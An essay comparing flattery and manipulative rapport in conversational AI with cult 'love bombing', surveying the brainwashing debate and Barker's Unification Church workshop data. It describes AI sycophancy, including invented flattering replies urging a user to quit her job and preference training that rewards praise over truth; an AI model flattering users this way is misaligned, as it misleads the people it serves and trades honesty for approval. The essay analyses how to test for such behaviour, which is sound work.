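# Telling Manipulative Rapport from Warmth in Conversational AI: Lessons from the Dispute over Cult Recruitment

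## Warmth, flattery and the comparison with cult recruitment

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually sound friendly. That friendliness can accompany good advice, unearned praise or an attempt to steer the user, and someone who sees only the reply may not be able to tell which. Sociologists and psychologists faced a similar problem from the 1970s on when they studied religious groups whose members surrounded newcomers with attention and affection. Some researchers thought these groups controlled people through special techniques, while others thought they relied on ordinary persuasion and friendship. The dispute produced several tests for telling manipulation from kindness, most of which also apply to assistants. They concern whether anyone could resist the influence, whether the influencer hides who they are or what they want, what the affection is for, whether praise depends on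 merit, whether other relationships weaken, what people lose by leaving, and what they later regret.

### Four replies to a business plan

In an invented example, a woman has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. Late one evening she shows an assistant her plan for a business that delivers home-cooked lunches to offices. The plan is weak because she expects 200 subscribers by the third month but has no way of finding them, and she has left out the cost of delivery. She says she will quit her job on Friday to start the business. Here are four replies she might get.

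| | Accurate | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Starting over in a new place is hard, and I can see how much work went into this. I don't think it can support you yet. Delivery costs are missing, and so is a way to reach 200 people. Could you keep the job and try one office for a month?" | "I'm so glad you showed me this! It's a brilliant plan, and you have exactly the instincts a founder needs. Trust yourself and go for it." |
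| Cold | "The plan omits delivery costs and has no source of subscribers. Do not resign on the strength of it." | "The plan is excellent. The projections are sound. Resigning is justified." |

Tone and truthfulness vary separately here. The two warm replies sound alike but give opposite advice, and the accurate advice appears in both a warm reply and a very different, cold one. Few assistants would produce the cold, flattering reply, but it shows that a reply can mislead her just as badly without being friendly.

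Warmth means expressed friendliness, care and interest in a person, whatever its purpose or accuracy. Rapport is the sense of mutual liking and understanding that builds up over a conversation or a relationship. A single reply can be warm, while the woman might develop rapport with the assistant after a month of talking to it every evening. Her sense that the liking is mutual can be strong whether or not the assistant feels anything.

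Flattery is praise or approval that the facts do not support. Scholars of communication usually include a motive in the definition. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes flattery between people as overt, excessive and often strategic praise that plays on someone's vanity to win a benefit. The definition used here omits motive, which makes it easier to apply. Anyone who knows a little about catering can check whether a lunch plan deserves to be called "brilliant", but nobody can tell from the reply what motivated the praise. Omitting motive also allows the definition to cover a friend who flatters out of affection.

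Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, approve of or praise a user more than the evidence warrants. It shows over many replies, whereas flattery can occur in one. When the approval concerns a user's conduct, feelings or self-image, as with the remark about a founder's instincts, it is called social sycophancy, and there is often no single right answer to check it against. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether a particular reply is sycophantic. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or view of herself, the reply must shift toward it, and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, which covers grounding in evidence, honest uncertainty and correction where the user needs it. A kind tone meets neither of the last two conditions. By this rule, both flattering replies are sycophantic, including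 the cold one, and the warm, accurate reply is not.

The rule also applies to a reply that contains no false statement. Suppose the assistant praises the menu, says that office workers would like better lunches, and stops there. Both remarks may be true, but the user still hasn't heard about delivery costs, and Li and colleagues count omitting a needed correction as a possible loss of integrity. Checking the reply sentence by sentence won't reveal the omission, so the rater has to ask what a competent adviser would have mentioned.

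### When influence becomes manipulation

None of this settles whether the warm, flattering reply is manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. A milder version requires only that the person not notice the influence, but this excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. A version broad enough to cover every non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. Trickery accounts hold that the manipulator induces a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that does not fit the situation, as Iago does to Othello. These accounts do not easily cover charm offensives and emotional blackmail, which need not involve a trick. Pressure accounts fit emotional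 blackmail better. They place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, where the manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, for example by sulking or withdrawing friendship. Most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

The accounts of manipulation disagree about the replies to the lunch plan. On a trickery account, the warm, flattering reply looks manipulative because it leaves the user with a false belief and more confidence than she should have. Some versions also require the influencer to know that the belief is false, which is an awkward condition to apply to software. The reply doesn't pressure her, though it would if the assistant added that it would be disappointed to see her back out. Whether it bypasses her reason depends on whether feeling liked takes the place of checking the figures. The broadest definitions could count even the warm,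 accurate reply as manipulative, because its kind opening makes the criticism easier to accept without giving a reason to accept it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

A narrower definition is more useful for sorting warm replies. Under this definition, rapport is manipulative when it moves a person both by means other than good reasons and toward ends the person has not accepted. Comforting a grieving friend meets only the first condition, because the friend wants the comfort. A salesperson who argues openly for a product the customer never asked about meets only the second, because the salesperson offers reasons. The definition leaves out well-meant tricks that help a person stick to a decision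 she has already made, which many philosophers would call manipulative and at least a little wrong.

### The Unification Church and "love bombing"

The older dispute centered on the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Most sociologists call such groups new religious movements; their critics call them cults. Moon's missionaries reached the West in the late 1950s but made few converts until he settled in the United States and toured the country in the early 1970s. Eileen Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes the Western converts as disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. She doubts that there were ever more than a few thousand of them in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s. But they were very visible, selling flowers and approaching strangers in the street, and Moon married them in mass ceremonies, often to partners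 they had just met. Bewildered parents concluded that the church had some nearly irresistible method, and some paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

The Unification Church recruited through residential workshops. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent under an assumed identity at one of them, Camp K in Northern California. She had expected hunger and lack of sleep, but her hosts let her sleep until she was tired of lying in bed and fed her about five times a day. She sat through three lectures a day, which bored her, with songs before and after each. Between lectures she had volleyball, poems and a talent show. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls a similar mismatch between expectation and experience when she first met members, at a London conference where the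 only odd thing was that the young hosts smiled slightly too much.

Galanti had mentioned that she liked to dance, so the group urged her to choreograph a number for the show. She had about five minutes to invent it and teach it to fifteen people, and she thought the result was simple and rather silly. At least a dozen people told her afterwards that it was great, and she enjoyed hearing this even though she knew it wasn't true. When a member called Jane praised her for being unusually open, Galanti recognized the technique immediately, but then found herself thinking that the compliment was probably true. By Sunday she had grown fond of Jane and felt guilty about deceiving her. Her opinion of the doctrine hadn't changed, but she had stopped thinking about the church's long fundraising hours and its treatment of members. She wrote that the group seemed good by association because the people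 in it did.

The technique was already known as love bombing, which means giving a newcomer concentrated attention and affection. American members of the church began using the phrase in the 1970s, and they meant it kindly. An older version of Wikipedia's *Love bombing* quotes Moon in 1978 on members who smile even at four in the morning, "This is why we talk about love bomb". Outsiders were more suspicious. A writer in The New York Review of Books described a drill that members learned to practice on prospects, which combined flattery, a constant loving smile and a gaze fixed two inches behind the other person's eyes. The phrase is now also applied to romance scams and abusive partners. Galanti, who had seen love bombing up close, could not decide whether it was sincere or manipulative. If her hosts wanted her to join because they believed it would save her soul, she was not sure that their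 affection was dishonest.

### Where the comparison helps and where it is weak

Unlike a cult recruiter, an assistant isn't trying to convert people or add members, so its flattery needs another explanation. Part of the explanation is preference training, which teaches a model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In a common version, raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the assistant until its replies score well. Raters comparing the two warm replies to the lunch plan might favor the flattering one, because praise is pleasant to read and few of them will work out the delivery costs. If they choose it 55 times in 100, the scoring model learns to rate such replies slightly higher, and the adjustment repeats that slight preference across a very large number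 of examples. The resulting flattery can be conspicuous even if nobody intended it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering. Li and colleagues also warn that training can favor rapport over truthfulness when it rewards user satisfaction at the expense of truth.

The people on the receiving end are much alike in both settings. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people and led them to rate the computer more highly, even when they recognized the praise as insincere or inaccurate. Galanti had the same experience with the dance. Recognizing flattery as insincere is therefore a poor defense against it. Loneliness may also matter in both settings. *What is love bombing?* quotes, at second hand, 1999 testimony to a Maryland task force that campus recruiters usually looked for students who seemed vulnerable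 and alone. The woman with the lunch plan would have been a natural prospect for them, and she may well turn to an assistant without being recruited.

The history of the church also shows the harm that bad tests can do. Parents who took devotion and constant smiling as proof of mind control hired kidnappers. A test that mistakes friendliness for manipulation would do less damage to an assistant's users, but it would still push developers toward the cold replies in the table. A test that misses flattery would do nothing to keep the woman from resigning on Friday.

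In other respects the two cases differ. A recruiter has the help of a group. On the Saturday evening at Camp K, members sat in a circle and named the best part of the day. Galanti's had been the volleyball, but after hearing others mention the lectures and the film about the church, she said that she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people. An assistant talking to one person in private has no group to influence them in this way. But Du and colleagues point out that privacy also has a drawback, because there are no onlookers to laugh at the praise. A colleague reading the woman's conversation with the assistant might have asked about delivery.

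Recruiters also have intentions. Whatever else Jane felt, she wanted Galanti to join. Du and colleagues hold that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals, and philosophers disagree about whether something without intentions can manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk, whose view is one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation requires only disregard for whether the influence shows people real reasons. On that view, a system that selects whatever keeps users talking could manipulate them without intending to.

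Scale is the last large difference. Jane could praise only one newcomer at a time, while a small change in training alters an assistant's replies to very many people at once. It also makes assistants much easier to study. A researcher can give a model the lunch plan a thousand times, change one sentence, and count how often the praise changes, whereas nobody could repeat Galanti's weekend with a worse dance to see whether the praise changed.

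### What a test has to do

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some think none is possible. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, we identify the feature that prompted the charge and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Each of the proposed tests, from irresistible force to later regret, looks for a candidate feature. A test is sound if it separates clear cases, if independent raters or measures give the same results, and if those results predict later harm or regret.

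A test that separates clear cases must at least distinguish the warm, accurate reply from the warm, flattering one. Measuring the amount of affection fails because both replies are affectionate. A good test should also distinguish the dozen admirers of Galanti's dance from a friend who had seen her dance well and told her so.

Raters agree easily on trivial features, such as the number of exclamation marks, but learn little from them. They find it harder to agree on whether a reply left out something the user needed to hear. Li and colleagues tried their rule in a pilot with 48 items, and they call the evidence preliminary.

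Prediction is the hardest requirement to meet. If a test marks certain replies as manipulative, people who receive many of them should more often lose money, drift away from friends, or later wish they had heard something different. Otherwise the test may reflect only a dislike of gushing. Regret is both one of the proposed tests and one of the outcomes the other tests should predict, so a test based on regret must be checked against a separate measure of harm. The woman might regret quitting even after honest advice, or lose her savings and remain grateful to the assistant that cheered her on.

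## What sociologists disputed: a difference in kind or in degree

The brainwashing thesis held that some groups convert or hold members by techniques that override their capacity to choose, so joining the Unification Church would differ in kind from joining a convent or the army. This gave parents who hired kidnappers to recover an adult child grounds for a belief they needed, that the child had never really chosen to join. Most sociologists who had studied such groups saw only a difference in degree. They thought recruits responded to friendship, group pressure and their own wishes, as people do everywhere. Which view is right affects what a test of manipulation should look for. A rater can search for the special technique if manipulation differs in kind from ordinary influence. If the difference is only one of degree, someone has to measure the influence and defend a cutoff.

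### From prison camps to weekend workshops

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who also worked for the CIA, brought the word "brainwashing" into English in the early 1950s, translating it from a Chinese expression meaning "wash brain". Hunter described a process of hypnosis, drugs and conditioning that could turn a captive into "a human robot", and he thought it did not always require violence.

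The psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein, who both published books on Chinese indoctrination in 1961, described more modest effects. *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) recounts that the great majority of Lifton's Western subjects confessed because their survival depended on it, but kept their convictions. Very few moved significantly toward Maoism, chiefly a Jesuit whom Lifton called Father Simon and a missionary's daughter whom he called Miss Darrow, and even they did not change completely. Father Simon had already thrown himself into Catholicism, American know-how and Chinese life in turn. Miss Darrow felt so guilty toward her parents that she could not open letters from home. Lifton thought these histories were necessary to explain their partial conversions.

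Schein judged the indoctrination of American prisoners in Korea a relative failure, given the resources the Chinese had put into it. The prisoners were physically weak but mentally alert. He rejected the word "brainwashing" in favor of "coercive persuasion," and he considered imprisonment so important that he made physical confinement part of the definition.

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe applied this research to religious groups whose members were formally free to leave. Singer held that the psychological bond in such groups could be more powerful than a gun to the head. Ofshe argued in a 1987 court document that hypnosis was central to auditing, the Church of Scientology's counseling procedure. Love bombing looked so sinister to supporters of this version of the thesis because they believed affection and guilt could keep members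 from leaving without physical confinement.

### The argument for a difference in kind

Supporters of the thesis needed several premises to extend it from a prison camp to a pleasant weekend in Northern California, and critics attacked each one.

The supporters' argument depended on the captors' techniques having worked. Critics replied that Lifton and Schein had mostly found people who complied without believing. Anthony and Robbins also cite a 1956 review of the Korean data, which concluded that the prisoners who did embrace communist ideas had sympathized with them somewhat from the start. The sociologist James Richardson added that the evidence was thin. Lifton had studied 40 people and described only 11 in detail, and Schein's original work drew on 15 American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. Small samples weaken both sides, since 40 people cannot establish that a technique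 never works, but the supporters' argument required the techniques to work reliably.

Psychological pressure also had to be an adequate substitute for force. Thomas Robbins, another sociologist, objected that this stretched the word "coercion". In ordinary speech, a coerced person has knowingly received an order and a threat, whereas a newcomer showered with affection has received neither. Robbins conceded that seductive appeals sometimes change people more than captivity does, but he suggested that they succeed partly because they are less coercive and so provoke less resentment. He also asked whether someone who loves a spouse is a prisoner of the marriage. His objection is a good reason not to call love bombing coercion, but it does not show that love bombing is harmless, because influence that nobody resents can be harder to resist.

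Some supporters argued that groups did not need force because converts entered a hypnotic or dissociated state in which the group could implant beliefs. Anthony and Robbins reply that researchers have studied this question closely and agree that hypnosis is not an effective way to make people act against their morals or interests. They add that an observer cannot reliably tell a hypnotized person from an unhypnotized one. If so, nobody could refute a claim that a particular group used hypnosis, and they argue that a court should not accept such a claim as evidence.

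A survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s suggested that recruits' own wishes made more difference than they should have if the techniques were as powerful as supporters claimed. Anthony and Robbins report that the sociologist Robert Wuthnow scored people on their exposure to new religions, their tolerance of social experiment, and their freedom from family and career ties. Among those who scored high on all three, seven in eight felt drawn to unorthodox Eastern groups and half had taken part in one. As few as 5 percent of very low scorers felt any attraction. Personal distress made little difference unless these other conditions were present.

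Supporters answered that recruiters deliberately sought out the vulnerable. Robbins thought any new movement would do this, because people without spouses, careers or children have less to lose by joining. He would have suspected a hypnotic device if the groups had recruited many middle-aged executives with large families. But a recruit can be both willing and misled. The woman with the lunch plan hopes to hear that it is good, so she is more likely to believe a flattering reply, even if it is dishonest.

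Finally, the techniques had to produce and keep converts. Barker found that most people who attended Unification Church workshops did not join and that most who joined soon left, so she concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Richardson pointed to The Family, formerly the Children of God, which had only about 3,000 adult members after more than 57,000 people had joined over 25 years. Supporters could still say that those who refused or left had never been vulnerable enough for the techniques to work on them.

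Robbins anticipated this reply and took it as a sign that evidence alone could not settle the dispute, which he thought depended on definitions and values. Hardly any voluntary group practices brainwashing if the definition requires physical force, but under a definition as broad as one that Schein sometimes used, fraternities and respected religious orders practice it too. Observers also choose whether to describe a group as its members would or as a hostile outsider would, so the same chanting can be called devotion or a trance. Robbins noted that some former members praised the warm, family-like atmosphere of the centers where they recovered after deprogramming, and he asked whether this could also be love bombing. He found the same inconsistency among the groups' defenders, who described cults sympathetically and deprogrammers harshly.

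Robbins was right that evidence cannot determine how much pressure is too much, but he underrated its ability to test claims of brainwashing once the term is defined. Barker's findings count heavily against the claim that brainwashing can convert nearly anyone, at least for the workshops she studied. But no findings could count against brainwashing if it is defined circularly, as a technique that works only on the few people who succumb to it. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* relays a critic's account of an extreme case in Argentina, where prosecutors took members' denials that they were victims as evidence that someone had manipulated them. A test for manipulation by an assistant would fail in the same way if its designers counted a user's satisfaction as proof of harm.

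### The 1986 report and the Fishman ruling

Courts wanted to know what psychologists as a profession thought. In 1983 a board of the American Psychological Association began planning a task force on the subject, which Singer came to chair. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) treated the difference as one of degree, a less extreme position than the thesis their critics attacked. They sided with clinicians who held that physical threats were rare in cult conversions, that the convert's personality and actions mattered, and that brainwashing was one end of a continuum of influence. They even suggested asking how far a particular group misused its techniques and how far these had harmed a particular person, instead of whether members were brainwashed.

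The task force's definition of a cult caused more trouble. It required excessive devotion, unethically manipulative techniques, and actual or possible harm to members, their families or the community. Anyone who used it had to decide that a group was manipulative before calling it a cult, so the claim that cults manipulate people was true by definition. The task force acknowledged that no reliable data compared harm in cults with harm in society at large, and that every study it reviewed had serious flaws. It nonetheless concluded that a significant percentage of members were clearly harmed.

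In December 1986 Thomas (1986), an assistant to the board, told the task force that most of the board's members thought the report was good, but that they wanted independent reviewers to read it because of the size of the issues (*APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*). Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, found it unscientific in tone and biased. He noted that the claim about a significant percentage rested on no data, and he asked who could say what counts as exploitation. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that "brainwashing" was a sensationalist term that explained nothing. He said he had no sympathy for Moon, and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about techniques of persuasion.

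The board rejected the report on May 11, 1987. It wrote in the American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) that the report in general "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". It cautioned the task force's members not to imply that the association supported their positions, and asked them not to distribute the report without mentioning that the board had found it unacceptable. The board took no side on the underlying question because, after much consideration, it did not believe that it had "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position on this issue".

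Later writers often left out that last statement. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, collected examples from Italy, including a 1997 radio program on which the scholar Massimo Introvigne said that the association had declared brainwashing nonexistent. Both were critics of Introvigne's position, but the memorandum supports their reading that the board rejected one report and left the theory undecided. They add that the association's division for the psychology of religion also declined to settle the matter in 1990, because its leaders found no consensus that enough research existed to equate the usual influence techniques of religious groups with "mind control".

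In the same year, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in a criminal case, *US v. Fishman* (1990). Prosecutors had charged Stephen Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for dishonestly obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He planned an insanity defense and blamed Scientology's influence for part of his condition. Singer was ready to testify that Fishman had been eccentric and highly suggestible before he met the church, and that its techniques then worked on a mind already in that state. Ofshe would have described a long, organized program to make Fishman see the fraud as acceptable. The judge allowed Singer to testify about Fishman's state of mind but excluded the theory of coercive persuasion in religious groups because the relevant scientists did not generally accept it. He also excluded Ofshe's testimony.

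The ruling only partly supported the critics' reading of the classic studies. Prosecutors argued that Lifton and Schein had both treated physical force as intrinsic to thought reform. The judge disagreed and quoted a passage in which Schein extended his model to anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces from leaving the influencing situation". Both sides could therefore cite Schein, who included confinement in his definition but discussed a much wider range of cases. The ruling settled what an expert could tell a jury in that case, and the judge did not have to decide whether the theory was true.

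### Four meanings of "brainwashing" and of "sycophancy"

Part of the confusion was over what "brainwashing" meant. The sociologist David Bromley complained in 1998 that it could refer to an organization's structure, its process, the intent of the people running it, its effect on members, or some combination of these. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, infer that a program of brainwashing can exist and still fail to change anyone's mind. China's treatment of Western prisoners, as Lifton described it, had the structure, process and intent, but little lasting effect on most of them. Barker's findings about who joined and who left concern the effect, so they cannot be used to determine what the people running a workshop were trying to do.

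"Sycophancy" can mean the same four things, as the flattering reply to the lunch plan illustrates.

| Meaning | Brainwashing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A closed community that controls members' time and company | A training setup that rewards replies people like |
| Process | Praise, lectures and group pressure acting on a recruit | Replies that shift toward the woman's own view of her plan |
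| Intent | Leaders who want obedience | A developer who wants to please her so that she keeps subscribing |
| Effect | A member who believes and obeys | A woman with unfounded confidence who resigns on Friday |

Any of these can occur without the others. Preference training may reward flattery in general, yet the assistant might still mention the delivery costs that evening. It might flatter her even though nobody at the company wanted it to. She might laugh at the flattery, do the sums and keep her job, or she might read only the kind opening of an honest reply and resign anyway.

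People who ignore these differences can argue for a long time even when all of them are right. If a critic calls the assistant sycophantic because of how its developers trained it, which is a claim about structure, the company may answer with a claim about intent, that it never meant to flatter anyone. The rule Li and colleagues proposed concerns process, since a rater applies it to what the user said and how the reply moved toward it. A developer could use it to count flattering replies in a thousand conversations, but someone would have to follow the users to learn how many had quit their jobs.

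### Charges of bias

Each camp accused the other of dishonesty, with some grounds. Kent and Lindquist describe scholars on both sides who testified as expert witnesses in lawsuits about cults. Robbins, from the skeptical camp, warned that testifying could become a lucrative career and that regular witnesses might gradually make more extreme claims because their cases required them. Some religious groups sponsored academic events or hired scholars as consultants, and Zablocki and Beit-Hallahmi objected that researchers did not always disclose the money. Although Beit-Hallahmi had harshly reviewed the task force's report in 1987, in 2001 he criticized scholars for collaborating with the groups they studied.

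The groups had an obvious interest in the outcome. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008) recounts that The Family and an organization linked to Scientology issued statements dismissing the concept of brainwashing, and that they could cite academics who agreed with them.

Researchers on both sides had personal experience that bore on the dispute. Anthony and Robbins disclosed in 1974 that they had both been involved with the followers of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba. Anthony described an intense experience at Baba's tomb in 1969. He later heard a lawyer tell a conference about a young man who had left medical school to meditate and work as a janitor. A court had accepted this as evidence of brainwashing. Anthony realized that he had done much the same when he dropped out of graduate school to write mystical poetry and work in a bookstore. A publisher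 owned by the Unification Church later reprinted the essay in which he told this story. Among those who defended the idea of brainwashing, the sociologist Janja Lalich and the social psychologist Alexandra Stein had each spent years in a political cult. Such experiences could distort researchers' judgment or help them notice something that outsiders miss, so they are a reason to check the work but not to dismiss it.

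Trying to stay neutral did little to protect Barker from personal attacks. She waited about two years to study the Unification Church on her own terms, with public research money and a membership list she could sample at random. Opponents of the church still called her a Moonie. She appeared in court both for and against religious groups. When she testified for the prosecution of a guru, his defense told the jury that someone had likened her to a Nazi doctor at Auschwitz.

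Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the concept of brainwashing, charged more broadly in 1997 that the skeptical majority had blacklisted the idea, ridiculing or ignoring it instead of refuting it. He later complained that articles supporting it appeared only in marginal journals. Lalich similarly wrote that scholars who relied on former members risked losing publications and conference invitations. Zablocki's own case suggests the exclusion was not complete, since *Nova Religio*, a scholarly journal in the field, published his sixty-page defense of the theory. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* describes the furor that followed.

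Kent and Lindquist think the dispute stalled for a deeper reason, which is that scholars of cults did not agree on what would settle it. They draw on the sociologist Stephen Cole, who argued that the natural sciences advance because researchers share a core of accepted theory and agree on what would settle a question. In his view, sociology lacks such a core, so its researchers more often choose topics for personal or political reasons and fight over foundations. Other sociologists replied that smaller research programs with shared standards can make progress without a core for the whole discipline. Kent and Lindquist accept this in principle but find no such standards in research on cults, where scholars could not even agree whether former members' accounts were evidence.

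Their main example is a dispute that involved Kent. He had argued that the Rehabilitation Project Force, an internal program of the Church of Scientology, used brainwashing to keep members. He looked for specific features, including confinement, physical coercion, mistreatment and forced confessions. The sociologist Lorne Dawson accused him of prejudice and of relying too uncritically on former members. Dawson also wrote that he could not check the evidence, and that in some respects its truth did not matter. Kent and Lindquist treat this criticism as political rather than scientific. That is a little too convenient, because an objection to how someone gathered evidence is scientific even when it comes with an accusation of bias. The exchange still fits their diagnosis, because neither man could point to a finding that both would accept as decisive.

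### How the gap narrowed

Some later defenders of the brainwashing thesis gave up its most vulnerable claims. Zablocki denied that brainwashing had anything to do with overthrowing free will. He wrote that brainwashed people were unfree only in the sense that social and cultural constraints limit everyone. He admitted that he could not prove that brainwashing was the best explanation of members' commitment, and argued mainly that scholars should not rule it out while some groups made it so hard to leave. In his work on Scientology, Kent likewise shifted the question from how groups convert people to how they keep them.

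Lalich calls life in a demanding group "bounded choice". Members act within a narrow world of duty and control but remain responsible for what they do. In her words, "free will has not been taken away, but it has been restricted and distorted." She holds that groups typically do not use brainwashing during introduction and recruitment, because it takes time and many kinds of pressure. Galanti's weekend at Camp K would therefore not count. On Lalich's account, the narrowing that matters comes after a person joins, and neither a weekend nor a single flattering reply is long enough to show it.

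Barker started from the opposite position and moved some way toward the middle. Her work on the Unification Church had led her to reject simple claims of brainwashing, but she never thought that converts chose free of social influence. In 2006 she argued that sociologists should ask how far a person's position is open to negotiation instead of declaring the person wholly free or wholly controlled. Kent and Lindquist quote a later essay in which she described interviewing a woman convicted of terrorism, whose handlers had groomed her to become a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree", and thought that something similar probably happened in some closed communities.

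Kent and Lindquist read this as a sign that the question of free will may now be more or less settled. Others still hold opposing positions. Stein rejects the idea that members exercise any free will, while Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, maintains that a solid majority of scholars of religion reject the theory. Barker's "almost" still leaves room for choice. Grooming someone for a suicide attack is very different from inviting a stranger to a weekend of lectures and volleyball, but Zablocki, Lalich and Barker could place both on one scale of constraint, whereas Hunter's picture of human robots did not allow for degrees.

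## Irresistible influence as a test

Researchers can test Hunter's picture of human robots by counting how many people a technique works on. If it overrides people's capacity to choose, it should work on most people who encounter it, whatever they were like beforehand. In a 1977 textbook that Anthony and Robbins quote, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and colleagues described brainwashing as a single procedure that gets "a big, quick, reliable output in most people". If influence works slowly, and only on some people, Zimbardo and his colleagues would look for the explanation mainly in those people's traits, even if a few of them changed a great deal.

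Applying this test requires evidence of how many people gave in and whether they differed from those who did not.

### The London workshops

Barker collected both kinds of evidence on the Unification Church. She followed 1,017 people who began its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. A guest who liked the first two days could go on to a seven-day workshop, then a 21-day one, and then join. Anthony and Robbins give the share who remained at each stage.

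| Stage | Share of those who began |
|---|---|
| Two-day workshop | 100% |
| Seven-day workshop | 29–30% |
| 21-day workshop | 17–18% |
| Joined as a full-time member | 8–9% |
| Still a full-time member after one year | 5% |
| Still a full-time member after two years | 4% |

The ranges also include a smaller American study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, whose numbers were nearly the same up to the point of joining. In London, 4 percent was about 40 people.

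More than four in five guests went home before the 21-day workshop, and those who stayed presumably liked what they had heard. About half of those who reached the workshop joined, but this does not establish that the recruitment technique was powerful, because the counts alone are consistent with either growing pressure or self-selection.

Barker compared people who completed the workshops and joined with people who completed them and did not join, people who joined but soon left, and a control group of similar background who had not attended. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 workshop guests, as well as data on 1,621 applicants. If the workshops overrode people's dispositions, those who joined should have resembled those who attended the same three weeks of workshops and declined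 to join.

Anthony and Robbins report that converts had been more involved in organized religion as children than people in the other groups, and that they tended to come from conventional, respectable homes. Converts were more likely than the controls to say that they had been trying to improve the world when they began the first workshop, though people who joined and soon left said so even more often. Isolated, drifting and unhappy guests, who might seem the easiest to sway, mostly stayed out or left quickly. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book, Sexton (1984) notes that members differed most from everyone else when asked about their ideals at the time they met the church. They tended to say that they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

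Some of these differences rest on memory, and converts may have revised their own histories. Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements* that most people's accounts of a conversion become more selective over time. Childhood churchgoing is harder to misremember than a vague longing, so it is better evidence. Barker placed her answer much nearer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. Her later research supports her view of how long the influence lasts, since a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the church have left it.

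Anthony and Robbins give a much lower success rate, writing that no more than 0.05 percent of the people who visit a Unification center will still be associated with the movement two years later. Another summary of Barker's book gives fewer than one in 200, or 0.5 percent, so one of the two figures may have a misplaced decimal point. The lower figure fits badly with Barker's other numbers. If 4 percent of workshop guests are members two years later, 0.05 percent of visitors would mean that only one visitor in 80 began a workshop. Barker estimated that about one in 100 strangers approached on the street agreed to attend, and people who had already come to a center should have been much more willing. The higher figure is therefore more plausible for visitors, while the lower one is roughly what her estimates imply for strangers on the street. Neither is as reliable as the count of workshop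 guests.

### Levine's estimates and a survey of high-school students

Saul Levine, a psychiatrist in Toronto, studied several hundred young people who had left their families for close-knit religious, political or social groups. He estimated that if recruiters approached 500 people, 25 would visit the group and one would join. More than 90 percent of those who joined went home within two years. On these estimates, fewer than four visitors in 1,000 stay for two years, which again favors the higher figure for the Unification centers. Levine asked why supposedly sinister techniques so rarely worked.

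In 1980 Zimbardo and Hartley surveyed about 1,000 high-school students in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthony and Robbins report that 54 percent had encountered a cult or a cult recruiter at least once. Of these, 70 percent had never thought about joining, 1 percent were thinking about it, and 3 percent said they were members. The students had learned about cults mostly from hostile news coverage, yet more than half of the whole sample would have considered going to a cult function if invited.

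Students who had already met a recruiter were less willing to attend a meeting than the rest, at 45 percent compared with 60 percent. Anthony and Robbins ask how cults can be potent agencies of brainwashing if meeting them puts so many people off. That reads too much into a single survey. Zimbardo and Hartley themselves found that the students recruiters had contacted differed systematically from the others, so the gap might have existed before any recruiter spoke to them. Some students might also have already been to a meeting and seen no reason to go again. The survey is better evidence against the idea that recruits are passive. Students who had met a group at one of its own events, where they had presumably chosen to go, were more open to further contact than those approached in public places such as a campus.

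### What a low success rate leaves open

These numbers rule out a technique that converts nearly everyone, but the church might still have used a manipulative method that worked on a few people. Suppose a swindler writes to 10,000 strangers about an inheritance that does not exist and asks each for a small fee to release it. If ten pay and the rest throw the letter away, he has defrauded ten people. He has also lied to the other 9,990, and he is still to blame for that even though they didn't fall for it.

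Sexton reports that Barker's hosts smothered their guests with affection, left them no time to reflect, and held back important information about the church. He calls these a salesman's techniques on a larger scale and says they "work a bit, but not very well." Levine also thought recruitment was often somewhat manipulative, though he considered joining fundamentally voluntary.

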